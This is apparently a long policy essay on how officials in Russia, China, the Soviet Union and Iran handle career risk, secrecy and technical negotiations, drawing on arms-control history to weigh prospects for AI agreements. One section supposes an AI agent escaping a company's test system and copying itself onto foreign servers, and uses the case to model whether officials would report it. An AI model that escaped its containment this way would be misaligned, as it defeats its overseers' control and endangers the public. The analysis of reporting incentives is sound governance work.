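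Neither Liu's experiment nor the 2020 Russian survey included questions about AI. The Russian interviewers read out a list of eleven threats. Of the two closest to AI risk, half of the respondents considered Western cyberattacks on critical infrastructure a serious danger, but only about a fifth said the same of climate change, which came last. AI accidents, like climate change, could hurt everyone without anyone intending it. If Russian officials think about the two in the same way, they would pay less attention to a foreign proposal on shared AI risks than to one on AI-assisted attacks. This is a guess from an analogy, and a survey that included AI could easily refute it.

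It is harder to tell how honest the answers were. Rivera and colleagues looked for "cueing", in which members of the elite pick up the Kremlin's signals and adopt its positions. They found signs of it on Syria and China, but on other subjects respondents openly disagreed with Putin. He had often warned of a "colour" revolution, an uprising with Western support, but only 22% considered this a serious danger. He had also accused the United States of interfering in Russian politics during the elections of 2011–12, but 58% said that it had not. Some questions still made people uncomfortable. On the law against "foreign agents", 17% would not or could not give an opinion, and among managers of state companies this share had risen by 18 points.

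Respondents may not be as frank today. According to Re: Russia, the 2020 wave was still the latest in September 2023, so the survey's published results predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. OSW reports that Putin used to tolerate a limited range of opinions in the elite, but since 2022 has required its members to show publicly that they support the war and oppose the West. Good Authority, a political science site, expected many of them to repeat the Kremlin's arguments. A new survey might therefore get very uniform answers.

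The older answers still have some value, because an AI agreement might have to outlast Putin's rule. Rivera (2023), in *Ansichten der russischen Eliten zu militärischen Interventionen im Ausland*, points out that people a few steps below the top could one day move into government, so their views offer some idea of policy after Putin.

The invasion also shows how cautious officials can serve a reckless policy. In Meduza's *How Russia’s elites went from dreading war to fearing peace* (2025), the journalist Farida Rustamova discusses why many senior officials soon supported an invasion that had shocked them. By the end of March 2022, even members of the elite who had opposed it were rallying around Putin. Going along was the safer choice for each of them, but by all doing so they removed a possible obstacle to a very dangerous war.

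### Inspections and inaction in China

The best evidence on career risk comes from what Chinese officials did, so it doesn't depend on their answering questions candidly. *Frightened Mandarins* (Erik Wang, 2022) studies the 2,905 anti-corruption inspections that China's provinces carried out in their counties between 2013 and 2017. Half lasted 39 days or less, and local officials learned of each one only a few days in advance.

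Local governments in China own urban land, and officials propose plots for auction to developers. Wang used the area they proposed as a measure of how much work they were doing. He collected records of 545,753 plots from 2012 to 2017, including those that never sold, and compared counties under inspection with counties that were not. In his main model, an inspection reduced the area proposed in the following month by about 15%. When he compared only counties with the same recent history of inspections, the drop was about 25–40% and continued into the third and fourth months.

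Wang argues that the inspections frightened honest officials as well as corrupt ones. He studied auctions partly because China introduced them to prevent corruption in land sales, so the drop is less likely to mean only that corrupt deals had stopped. Chinese officials have so many rules to follow that they take shortcuts to get anything done, such as temporarily borrowing money from one project's budget for another. Inspectors can punish these shortcuts even when nobody has profited, and their promotions depend on how many cases they find. Officials have a saying for the safest response: "Do less work, make fewer mistakes; do no work, make no mistakes."

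Another possible explanation is that officials were busy answering the inspectors' questions. But most inspections ended within six weeks, so this would not easily explain an effect in the fourth month. A more serious limitation is that proposing land for sale is routine work. The study shows that frightened officials do less, but that is not always bad, since many Chinese cities arguably built too much.

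The effect of such caution on AI safety would depend on which actions need an official's approval. If a company needs approval to release a frontier model, an official who fears blame may delay, which could make everyone safer. But if an official has to sign an order to shut down a model that is already running, the same fear may lead them to leave a dangerous system on. An AI agreement would therefore work better with cautious officials if it required permission to continue, so that a project would stop if the official did nothing.

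Negotiators face the same asymmetry. Inspectors can identify who made a concession years later, but nobody in particular is to blame when a round of talks ends without agreement. A negotiator might therefore refuse an offer that his own government would have liked.

Officials also cannot avoid punishment simply by staying idle. In 2015 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, called idleness in office another form of corruption, and county governments have since run small campaigns against it. An official in charge of AI safety could be punished either for acting or for failing to act, and would probably look for activity that carries no risk, such as holding meetings and issuing general principles.

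Fear also changes who joins the government. *The Impact of Anticorruption Enforcement on China's Entry-Level Civil Servants*, from Stanford University's SCCEI, summarises a 2020 study by Jiang, Shao and Zhang. For each additional senior official under investigation in a province, that year's recruits reported 22% fewer college activities and 19–25% fewer significant achievements. They were also less likely to come from poorer families. The suggested explanation is that the anticorruption campaign cut informal income, so able people and people who needed the money looked for better-paid work elsewhere. Student leadership was among the traits that Liu's respondents valued most, so the campaign may have driven away the candidates they wanted. The damage would take decades to reach the top of the hierarchy, but a ministry that needs young AI specialists would notice it immediately.

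Anti-corruption drives have had similar effects in democracies. Wang cites examples from New York and the police of New South Wales, but he expects the effects to be worse in China, which has no independent press or opposition to monitor officials and so relies more heavily on formal rules.

### Leaders who take military risks

The leader makes most decisions about strategic risks, and research on these decisions concerns war. Jessica Weeks, in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), argues that dictatorships differ from one another as much as they differ from democracies. In some, senior figures in the regime can punish a leader whose foreign policy fails. Where those figures are civilians, they tend to be sceptical of using force, and Weeks finds such regimes no more warlike than democracies. Military officers are readier to approve of force than civilians are. In a personalist regime, nobody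 can reliably restrain or remove the leader, and the people who come to lead such regimes are often willing to use violence.

Selection and restraint matter equally in this theory, which suggests that a country can become more dangerous without changing its leader. China had the features of the safer civilian type when its top leaders shared power. As Xi has removed people who might have restrained him, it has moved towards the personalist type, as Russia did earlier under Putin. One problem with the classification is that military governments may be more common in countries with threatening neighbours, which would be more likely to fight under any government.

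A leader's own past may matter too. Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, compared the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004 with records of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. The chance that a leader would start a dispute in a given year was 12% for those who had never served in the armed forces, 13% for those who had seen combat, 17% for former rebels and 18% for those who had served without seeing combat. Horowitz and Stam suggest that this last group is comfortable with military force but has not learned how much harm it does.

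This result depends heavily on the political system. Horowitz and Stam found that service without combat added about 15 percentage points in very autocratic states, but made a difference of only about one point in other states. Combat experience added about eight points in very autocratic states and did not increase the risk elsewhere. One explanation is that leaders everywhere have such inclinations, but only unconstrained leaders can act on them. Horowitz and Stam also think that very autocratic systems tend to bring violent people to power.

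Xi was a serving officer in a military office in Beijing from 1979 to 1982, so he probably belongs to the group with military service but no combat. Putin is harder to place because he served in the KGB, which was not an army. We can infer little about either man from these figures, because they are averages over more than a century, and even an 18% annual chance means that a leader starts no dispute in about four years out of five.

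Research on leaders and war may not carry over to AI, because an AI accident, unlike a military dispute, may happen without anyone ordering it. A leader who likes using force might rush AI into weapons, which would increase the danger, but he might also insist on strict testing because he wants weapons he can control. The research is therefore better evidence about whether a leader would give up a military advantage than about whether he would accept safety checks.

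### Bad advice

Even a cautious leader can take a large risk if nobody tells him about it. Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) attributes many of the conflicts that states start and then lose to the way leaders organise their advisers. Agencies give the best information when they all have access to the leader and can see one another's reports, because each can then expose the others' errors. But well-informed officials who talk to one another are also better able to punish the leader. A leader who fears them may keep the agencies apart or leave them out of his decisions, which makes him safer from his own officials but more likely to misjudge his enemies.

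Jost supports the argument with data from many countries and detailed histories of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. India and the United States are democracies, so elected leaders can have this problem too, though dictators usually have more to fear from disloyal officials. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a leader who has already decided on war may shut out his advisers to avoid hearing their objections.

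An AI developer with close ties to the state would be well placed to exploit a system in which each body reports to the leader separately. Suppose the developer reports that its new model has passed every test. The industry ministry has engineers who would notice that the tests were too easy, but the ministry never sees the tests. Nobody has lied, yet the leader approves a model that he would have rejected after a single meeting with the developer, the ministry and the security service. Foreign experts could do some good just by giving the same briefing to several agencies at once.

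### Reporting an AI accident abroad

Suppose the deputy head of a government agency learns late one night that an AI agent has escaped from a state-backed company's test system and is copying itself onto servers in other countries. Foreign governments could shut down those servers if they knew where to look. The agency has a channel for reporting incidents, and the official has to decide whether to use it without waiting for permission.

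If he cares only about his career, he will compare two dangers. Reporting may bring punishment for embarrassing the state or revealing a secret. Silence may also bring punishment, but only if the accident comes to light and his superiors then blame him for hiding it. He will report if

chance of punishment for reporting × its severity < chance of discovery × chance of blame × severity of punishment for silence

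The following numbers are invented. For an official, losing his post has a severity of 1. If he reports an accident, he has a 40% chance of losing his post. If he keeps quiet, there is a 25% chance that the accident comes out, and if it does, a 60% chance that he takes the blame.

| Situation | Expected loss from reporting | Expected loss from silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0.40 | 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 | Stay silent |
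| Standing orders to report cut the chance of punishment to 10% | 0.10 | 0.15 | Report |
| No instructions, but foreigners have an 80% chance of finding out | 0.40 | 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 | Report |
| Standing orders, but the punishment is a treason sentence with a severity of 10 | 0.10 × 10 = 1.00 | 0.15 | Stay silent |

Now suppose the chance of a disaster is 2% if he reports and 10% if he does not. His silence makes a disaster five times as likely, but his calculation leaves out this strategic risk.

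Most people are less selfish than this. With no instructions, reporting leaves the official worse off than staying silent by 0.25 of the value of his job, and reduces the chance of disaster by 8 percentage points. He would therefore report if preventing a disaster mattered to him a little more than three times as much as his job, as it easily would to many people. If he thinks that only one such alarm in ten is real, preventing a disaster would have to matter about 31 times as much. Technical knowledge would help, because an official who can tell a real alarm from a false one needs less courage to report it.

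The official would probably refer the matter to his superior. This protects him, but his superior then faces the same choice. If the news has to pass through four people and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, it gets through only 41% of the time. If each takes three hours to decide, the news arrives 12 hours late.

There is some evidence that punishing concealment works. In a doctoral thesis, the economist Yongwei Nian studied a 2009 reform that penalised Chinese officials for falsifying economic data. Exaggeration fell by an amount equal to 5% of reported growth, or about half a percentage point for a county reporting 10% growth. Officials also put more effort into real development. But those officials were reporting to superiors who wanted accurate figures. The leadership may want to know about an AI accident just as much, but not want foreigners to know.

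The table suggests that another government could usefully ask for standing orders to report accidents. Like written permission for Russian scientists, these orders would need to bind the security service, or the last row of the table would still apply. Better ways of detecting accidents from outside would also help, even if they never detected one, because they would make staying silent riskier. Officials would no doubt watch closely what happened to the first person who used the channel.

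## Records of earlier technical negotiations: Soviet arms control and the Iran nuclear deal

Nobody outside government has good records of how authoritarian officials discuss AI in private, but such records do exist for past negotiations over nuclear and biological weapons. Those negotiations also concerned dangerous technology that few diplomats understood and that the armed forces kept secret. Four episodes, three Soviet and one Iranian, are documented well enough to show who negotiated, what they knew and whether their governments complied with the agreements.

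### Diplomats who did not know their own missiles

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and led to American and Soviet agreements in 1972 and 1979 that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, headed the first Soviet delegation, and Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov was its senior military officer. The Washington Monthly's *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* describes a session at which Semenov became confused about which missile was larger, the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9. The SS-9 was several times heavier. Ogarkov corrected him, then asked an American delegate to stop discussing Soviet hardware in such detail, because such matters "need not concern our civilian colleagues".

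Semenov's ignorance seems to have been normal. Veterans of the talks from both countries met in the US state of Georgia in May 1994, and Savranskaya and Welch prepared the transcript in *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, told the meeting that Soviet negotiators had never offered a figure for their own nuclear forces. They waited for the Americans to give one, then agreed or suggested a change. In the next day's transcript, from the National Security Archive, Dobrynin said he called a Soviet bomber by its Western name, Backfire, in his telegrams to Moscow because he did not know the Russian one. He once asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, why the negotiators could not visit an airfield to see the aircraft they were discussing, but secrecy made that impossible.

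Dobrynin was playing to an amused audience and admitted to some exaggeration, but the story about Ogarkov points the same way.

The problem was compartmentalisation rather than the way the party chose its diplomats. Dobrynin had a degree from the Moscow Aviation Institute and good connections at an aircraft design bureau. He had the education to understand the weapons but was not allowed to learn about them. Recruiting more engineers to the foreign ministry would have achieved little, since the General Staff would not have told them anything either. In AI talks, a foreign government could likewise meet a diplomat with a computer science degree who has never seen the safety tests of his own country's models.

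Soviet diplomats did not know their country's nuclear doctrine either. Dobrynin found it ironic that each side had spent years guarding against a first strike that neither intended, and thought that many issues "could have been solved on the spot" if this had been clear. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary under President Carter, partly disagreed. His main worry had been that, in a crisis in Europe, a Soviet planner might convince the leadership that it was safer to strike first. Better-informed diplomats could have explained Soviet thinking without removing that danger.

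The worst setback of the SALT II talks came in March 1977, when Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, brought a proposal for deep cuts to Moscow and the Soviet government rejected it without a counter-offer. Ignorance does not explain this rejection either. According to Dobrynin, the leaders had known roughly what was coming for about four months. They were angry that Carter had departed from an earlier understanding and was criticising their treatment of dissidents. Gromyko later accepted that failing to answer Vance had been a mistake, but a briefing on missiles is unlikely to have prevented it.

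### The Big Five

A Politburo commission, set up in 1969 to supervise the arms control negotiations, met in Moscow and brought together the people who knew about the weapons and the people who could make concessions. Insiders called it the Big Five, after its five member institutions: the defence ministry, the foreign ministry, the KGB, the party's Central Committee and the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production. In *The Big Five*, Savel'yev and Detinov (1995), who both took part in Soviet arms control decisions until 1991, describe how the commission worked. A second, less senior group, the Little Five, coordinated the agencies' positions. CNA (2024), an American defence research organisation, considers the two bodies a useful reference for how Russia could organise arms control policy now.

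The arrangement helps a foreign government because the defence ministry is less likely to sabotage a concession that its own minister helped to approve. It also lets civilians hear the soldiers' arguments before they become instructions. Dobrynin said that the commission "did a great service to us".

The commission did not give everyone the same knowledge, however. Georgy Kornienko, a senior diplomat who worked with the Five, knew only a little more than Dobrynin did. When Dobrynin became a party secretary in 1986 and joined such discussions, the military still impressed on the others that it had all the knowledge. The commission had existed since the first year of SALT, so bringing the agencies together did not by itself educate the diplomats, who took much longer to learn. By the mid-1980s, American veterans quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet style of negotiation* thought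 that Soviet civilians knew much more about American weapons than before and had more control over the talks than the military did. The American delegation still tended to know more about both arsenals.

The Soviet career system gave the talks more continuity than the American one did. Edward Rowny, the general who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff at SALT II, recalled in a memoir from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that his colleagues from other departments changed every year or two. He was the only person on the American team from start to finish. Most of the Soviet delegates had already worked on SALT I. China might not have this advantage in AI talks today because it has purged so many senior people since 2023.

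SALT could work despite the diplomats' ignorance because each country used satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines. Neither government had to trust the other side's figures or its negotiators' understanding of them. Satellites cannot count AI models, so the proposals for verifying AI agreements have to rely on other methods.

### A treaty that hid a weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's original draft would also have banned research and allowed inspections. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed, its Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme.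 Biopreparat, a new and supposedly civilian organisation, did much of the work. The whole programme had 40 to 50 research and production sites.

The Soviet biological weapons programme owed a good deal to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious protein chemist. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the party controlled scientific careers through the nomenklatura. The Politburo approved the president of the Academy of Sciences, a regional party committee approved the head of a laboratory, and a local one approved even an institute's librarian. Ovchinnikov rose fast in this system and became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers in the early 1970s. He knew that Soviet biology was falling behind the West. Zilinskas quotes a possibly apocryphal remark attributed to him, that the party would not pay for medicines, but "offer one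 weapon and you'll get full support".

Ovchinnikov had the expertise and access to the leadership that foreigners hope to find in a counterpart, and he used them to promote germ warfare. An AI researcher who wants more computing power from a government could easily end up promoting military uses of AI in the same way.

Much less is known about which of the treaty's negotiators knew of the programme. Soviet documents from the period remain secret, and very few civilians or officers had the necessary clearance, which was stricter than that for nuclear weapons. A 2019 paper from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, cites the view of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, that Foreign Minister Gromyko and the defence ministry practised cynical deception. If Shevchenko was right, Gromyko knew about the programme. The delegates who worked on the text may not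 have known, in which case they could have defended the treaty sincerely.

Many of the laboratory staff were also sincere. CISSM describes cover stories that varied with a person's clearance. The public story was that an institute did civilian research. Staff with some clearance were told that it worked on defence against biological attack, and only those with the highest clearance learned that it was developing weapons. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance. An inspector who interviewed 100 employees at random would have had about an even chance of meeting none of the 30. Some of the others must have guessed. Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist, thought that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

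The best evidence of what diplomats knew comes from 1990. The previous October, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, had defected to Britain. Soviet officials expected awkward questions, including about an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 that had begun near a military laboratory. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses Kremlin papers to show what happened when the foreign ministry suggested a little more openness:

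- On 5 January the ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that would have told the West that the outbreak was under investigation, and offered to exchange some information.
- On 10 January the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict the claim that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons.
- On 11 January Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the wording.

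Two party officials complained that Karpov had no right to disclose such information. A few months later Ken Alibek, a manager at Biopreparat, brought him a draft reply to an American and British protest. According to CISSM, Karpov answered that he knew that "none of what is written here is true". He had no power to stop his government from sending the reply.

His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, behaved much the same. In May 1990 James Baker, the US secretary of state, gave him a paper on the programme during a drive to Zagorsk, where CISSM lists a military virology institute. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be so, but would check. By August he had talking points from the office of Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member for the defence industry. They included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

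Writers differ on how much Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme. Leitenberg considers it certain that he knew of it while denying it to American and British leaders. Hoffman finds his role unclear before 15 May 1990, when Zaikov sent him a very selective account. Perhaps Gorbachev knew that the programme existed but not how large it was. His assurances would have been unreliable in any case, because he depended on reports from the people who ran the programme, and they lied to him.

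Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and promised to end it and dismiss the officials responsible, but he left them in their jobs. That September, Russia agreed to let British and American visitors into its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then demanded agreement on definitions and procedures before any visit. By 1994, CISSM says, the military was reversing everything that Russian diplomats conceded. The talks ended in 1996 without access, and the three laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

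Secrecy caused trouble in the United States too. After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, the FBI and the army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that it was continuing. Leitenberg doubts that this deception influenced the Soviet decision. The National Security Council found out about the operation only in 1971, and it ended within months once other agencies knew. No outside body could stop the Soviet programme so easily.

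### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

While Soviet officials were hiding the biological programme, Yevgeny Velikhov was inviting Americans to the edge of the country's main nuclear test site. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. President Reagan refused to do the same, partly because he doubted that anyone could verify a ban. That October Velikhov told Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, that foreigners could put seismometers around the test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. In May 1986 Velikhov, on behalf of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. According to Hughes's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran*, the aim was to show that seismic monitoring could verify a ban on all but small explosions.

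Velikhov was an insider, a plasma physicist who was vice-president of the Academy and an adviser on advanced weapons. By the time he wrote about disarmament for American physicists in 1989, he was also a member of the Central Committee. According to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), he and Gorbachev had been friends since their student days. He therefore knew many of the secrets the generals wanted to protect and could speak directly to Gorbachev, the one person able to overrule them.

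Spencer's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997* records Velikhov's account of what happened next. The defence ministry objected that even 300 km was too close to the site, and spoke of high treason. Anatoly Dobrynin, by then a party secretary, had promised his support. But at a tense Politburo meeting, held mainly to discuss the Chernobyl disaster, the members wanted more study. The Americans and their equipment were already in Kazakhstan. After the meeting, Velikhov asked Gorbachev what to do, and Gorbachev told him to follow the discussion. Velikhov took this to mean he could go ahead.

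Gorbachev's answer was vague enough that he could blame Velikhov if the project went wrong. Velikhov, a friend, was willing to take that political risk. A scientist who was not Gorbachev's friend would have been reckless to interpret the answer as Velikhov did.

The project also had formal approval. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, found the written permission, in which the Central Committee told the propaganda department to exploit the experiment. To satisfy the military, the agreement provided for switching off the monitors if Soviet testing resumed, which it did in February 1987. The monitors could therefore help show that a ban was verifiable without giving foreigners a recording of a Soviet nuclear test.

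They still produced useful science. In September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions to study how seismic waves travelled. Velikhov recalled that the waves faded about twice as fast in Nevada, where the Americans tested their bombs, as in the hard rock of Kazakhstan. The same reading at a distant station would therefore mean a smaller explosion in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. American analysts who did not allow for this difference would overestimate the size of Soviet tests, and Velikhov believed this was why the Soviet Union had been accused of exceeding the agreed limit of 150 kilotons.

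The political results are harder to establish. In August 1986, after the first readings from Kazakhstan, the US House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union continued its own halt. The provision never became law. Von Hippel and colleagues, who were friends of Velikhov and some of whom worked on the project, credit it with reviving support in Congress for a full ban, which helped lead to an end to American tests in 1992 and a treaty in 1996. In Kazakhstan, ordinary people may deserve more credit than the project for ending the tests. Sorbello and Fisk (2025), in *Kazakhstan Marks 36 Years Since the Last Nuclear Test at the Polygon*, note that the last test at Semipalatinsk, in October 1989, followed months of protests across the country.

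Velikhov's access did not always get him what he wanted. In February 1987 he proposed letting Americans visit Sary Shagan, where the Pentagon had said the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. The Central Committee rejected the idea within five days. Its staff feared that the visitors would see how old the equipment was. Velikhov finally took Americans there in 1989, and von Hippel called the lasers "a relic". Velikhov also failed to convince the leadership that Reagan's planned missile shield would not work, and told Spencer, "I was not strong enough."

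In September 1987 he got permission to take members of Congress to a radar near Krasnoyarsk. A party official, Vitaly Katayev, had already acknowledged in an internal memo that the radar violated a treaty on missile defence. That November the Big Five knew enough to admit the violation honestly, but recommended seeking American concessions first. When Shevardnadze admitted the violation publicly in 1989, he claimed that the leaders had needed time to learn the truth, although he had signed the 1987 recommendation himself. Combining knowledge with authority had helped the Soviet government coordinate its position, but had not made it candid about the radar.

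American officials could be just as obstructive. Soviet scientists waited about two years for permission to set up their own instruments in Nevada, and Velikhov says the permission came only after a visiting American official took a letter from him to Reagan. He also says the US Navy completely opposed a joint experiment to detect a nuclear warhead on a Soviet ship.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has suggested why such projects occasionally achieve a lot. Outsiders have few ways to influence policy in a centralised state, but an idea that persuades the top leader can have a large effect. This could apply to scientists' dialogues on AI, though only if one of the scientists has access to a leader as receptive as Gorbachev was.

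### Two physicists and the Iran deal

By early 2015 Iran had been negotiating for more than a year with the United States and five other powers over its nuclear programme. The diplomats were stuck on technical questions, especially how many of its uranium-enriching centrifuges Iran could keep. In February Iran sent Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, and the United States sent its energy secretary, Ernest Moniz. Moniz was a nuclear physicist who had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Salehi earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering in 1977, though they had not known each other there.

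Salehi had both expertise and authority, at least on the civilian nuclear programme, and few governments could have chosen someone like him. He understood the technology, ran the organisation that would have to carry out the agreement, and had been foreign minister. He also had access to Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader. Salehi later said that he had persuaded Khamenei to permit secret talks with the Americans in Oman, which began in 2012.

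Much of his work with Moniz concerned "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Americans wanted at least a year. A rough calculation shows why this needed experts. Producing that much material from natural uranium takes about 5,000 standard units of enrichment work, and one of Iran's basic centrifuges did about 0.9 units a year. With the roughly 19,000 machines it had installed, Iran would have needed

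5,000 / (19,000 × 0.9) = 0.29 years, or about three and a half months.

With 5,060 centrifuges, Iran's breakout time would be about 13 months. A stock of partly enriched uranium would shorten that time, because some of the work is already done, and so would better centrifuges. Negotiators could therefore reach the same breakout time with more centrifuges and less uranium, or the reverse. A diplomat defending a politically important number of centrifuges would need a specialist to tell him what he could safely accept in exchange.

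The final agreement of July 2015 allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges for ten years and limited its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kg for 15 years. Iran also agreed to stop enrichment at Fordow, its underground plant, and to redesign a reactor at Arak so that it would produce much less plutonium. Salehi and Moniz dealt with the science behind these limits, while the foreign ministers, Mohammad Javad Zarif and John Kerry, handled sanctions and the wider political terms.

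Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the result using cameras, seals and regular access to the declared sites, with a procedure for settling disputes over access to other sites within 24 days. The agreement therefore did not rest on trust between two physicists, which mattered because Salehi, though a helpful counterpart, had withheld information. In January 2019 he told Iranian television that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes like those it removed from the Arak reactor, and that he had told only the country's top authority.

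President Hassan Rouhani staked his reputation on the deal, and the speaker of parliament, Ali Larijani, helped get it through. Khamenei allowed the talks but said in April 2015 that he was neither for nor against the resulting framework. Like Gorbachev in 1986, he gave his negotiators enough freedom to act while distancing himself from the consequences.

Those consequences varied. Salehi said that during the parliamentary debate one member threatened to kill him and bury him in cement at Arak, but he kept his post until a new president replaced him in 2021. Abbas Araghchi, one of the chief negotiators, became foreign minister in 2024. But Abdolrasoul Dorri Esfahani, who had advised the team on banking, was sentenced in 2017 to five years in prison for spying, although the intelligence ministry had defended him. One service's approval did not protect him from another, a problem Dmitry Kolker's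 family also described in Russia. Advisers who work out the details may need more protection than the ministers publicly associated with the agreement.

The United States broke the agreement first, when President Trump withdrew in May 2018. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits, which Iran began to exceed in July 2019. An election can undo a government's promise as thoroughly as a dictatorship's purge of the officials who negotiated it.

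### Secrets, rulers and outside checks

| Episode | Access to secrets | Access to the ruler | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT | Officers had it, diplomats had very little | Through the Big Five | Satellites | Limits on missiles in 1972 and 1979 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A small circle, perhaps not the delegates | The programme's managers reached him through Zaikov and Yazov | None until visits in 1991 | About 20 years of violations |
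| Semipalatinsk | Velikhov knew much about weapons | Velikhov had direct access | Seismometers, unless testing resumed | Evidence that a test ban was verifiable |
| Iran deal | Salehi knew the civilian programme thoroughly | Salehi had direct access | IAEA inspectors | Iran kept the main limits for over three years |

The results in these four cases match the presence of independent checks more closely than the level of expertise. SALT limited missiles even though Soviet diplomats knew little about them, while some of the best Soviet biologists helped to violate a treaty that had no inspections. But four cases are too few to settle the matter, and the causation may be reversed. A government that means to cheat will refuse inspectors, so the agreements with good checks may have been the ones the parties already intended to keep.

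Access to the ruler seems to have decided whether an unusual proposal, good or bad, survived its opponents at home. Velikhov used his access to let in foreign seismologists, and Ovchinnikov used his to get money for weapons.

A change of leader is the most obvious rival explanation for the Soviet successes. Velikhov had advised the government since Brezhnev's time, but no Americans came to Semipalatinsk until Gorbachev was in power. Velikhov's main success before then was a halt to Soviet tests of anti-satellite weapons in 1983, which required no foreign visitors. But Gorbachev was also in power while his officials were lying about biological weapons. His attitude was therefore at most a necessary condition, and something else must explain why he opened one secret programme and not the other.

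Soviet leaders probably allowed the seismometers partly because the instruments would not reveal anything illegal. Opening the biological laboratories would have exposed a violation that was already 15 years old, and with every year of delay more officials had something to hide. If the same is true of AI, it would be easier to agree on checks before anyone has broken the rules. Letting governments declare past conduct without penalty might also help.

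Changes in the balance of power also matter. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that START I, the strategic arms treaty the superpowers signed in 1991, was a victory for the American idea of nuclear stability rather than a reconciliation of American and Soviet ideas. On this view, Soviet negotiators accepted American terms when they were better informed than Semenov had been but their country was weaker. Iran was also in a weaker position by 2015, because sanctions had cut deeply into its oil exports. Sanctions were already reducing those exports when the secret talks in Oman began, a year before Rouhani's election, so his arrival cannot fully explain the deal.

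All four cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to what usually happens. People remember Velikhov because the seismologists got in. Other Soviet scientists presumably made sensible proposals to foreign colleagues, heard nothing from Moscow, and were never mentioned in anyone's memoirs. Unofficial channels therefore look more successful than they were. Secret violations, however, look rarer than they were. The West learned about Biopreparat from defectors, and a similar programme with no defectors would not appear in any comparison.

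Researchers could reduce the first bias by starting with proposals instead of successes. Katayev's papers, which Hoffman used, contain thousands of pages from the Central Committee's defence staff, including the rejection of Velikhov's plan for Sary Shagan. Researchers could use them to count how often scientists asked to share sensitive information with foreigners, how often they got permission, and who supported them.

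## Official AI talks with China and the United Arab Emirates

Since 2024, other governments have held official talks with China about AI. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, to distinguish them from talks that include outside experts. Records of the talks will probably stay closed for decades, but governments usually announce who led each delegation and which agencies came. These lists show who heard the other side's arguments firsthand, and whose consent the negotiators would still have needed at home.

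### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that government experts would meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House named Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, as heads of the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials.

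The Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to the Chinese readout that Geopolitechs translated. His delegation included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the party's foreign affairs office. Neither government's list of participants includes its armed forces or intelligence services, so any promise about military AI or cyberattacks would have needed the approval of people who were not there.

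Yang's job was to manage relations with the United States, and the meeting largely reflected that. Each government explained its policies. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments reached no agreement and never held a second round in this format.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the channel did not survive the change of US president because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it, and no institution with technical knowledge of frontier models had a stake in it. This is plausible, but Biden still had eight months in office after Geneva in which a second round could have been held. The two governments' complaints about each other suggest instead that neither wanted a second round enough to make concessions for it.

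Biden and Xi themselves made the only specific promise of the period. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. The pledge has outlasted Biden's presidency, at least on paper. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CCTV, still listed it among the two countries' agreements.

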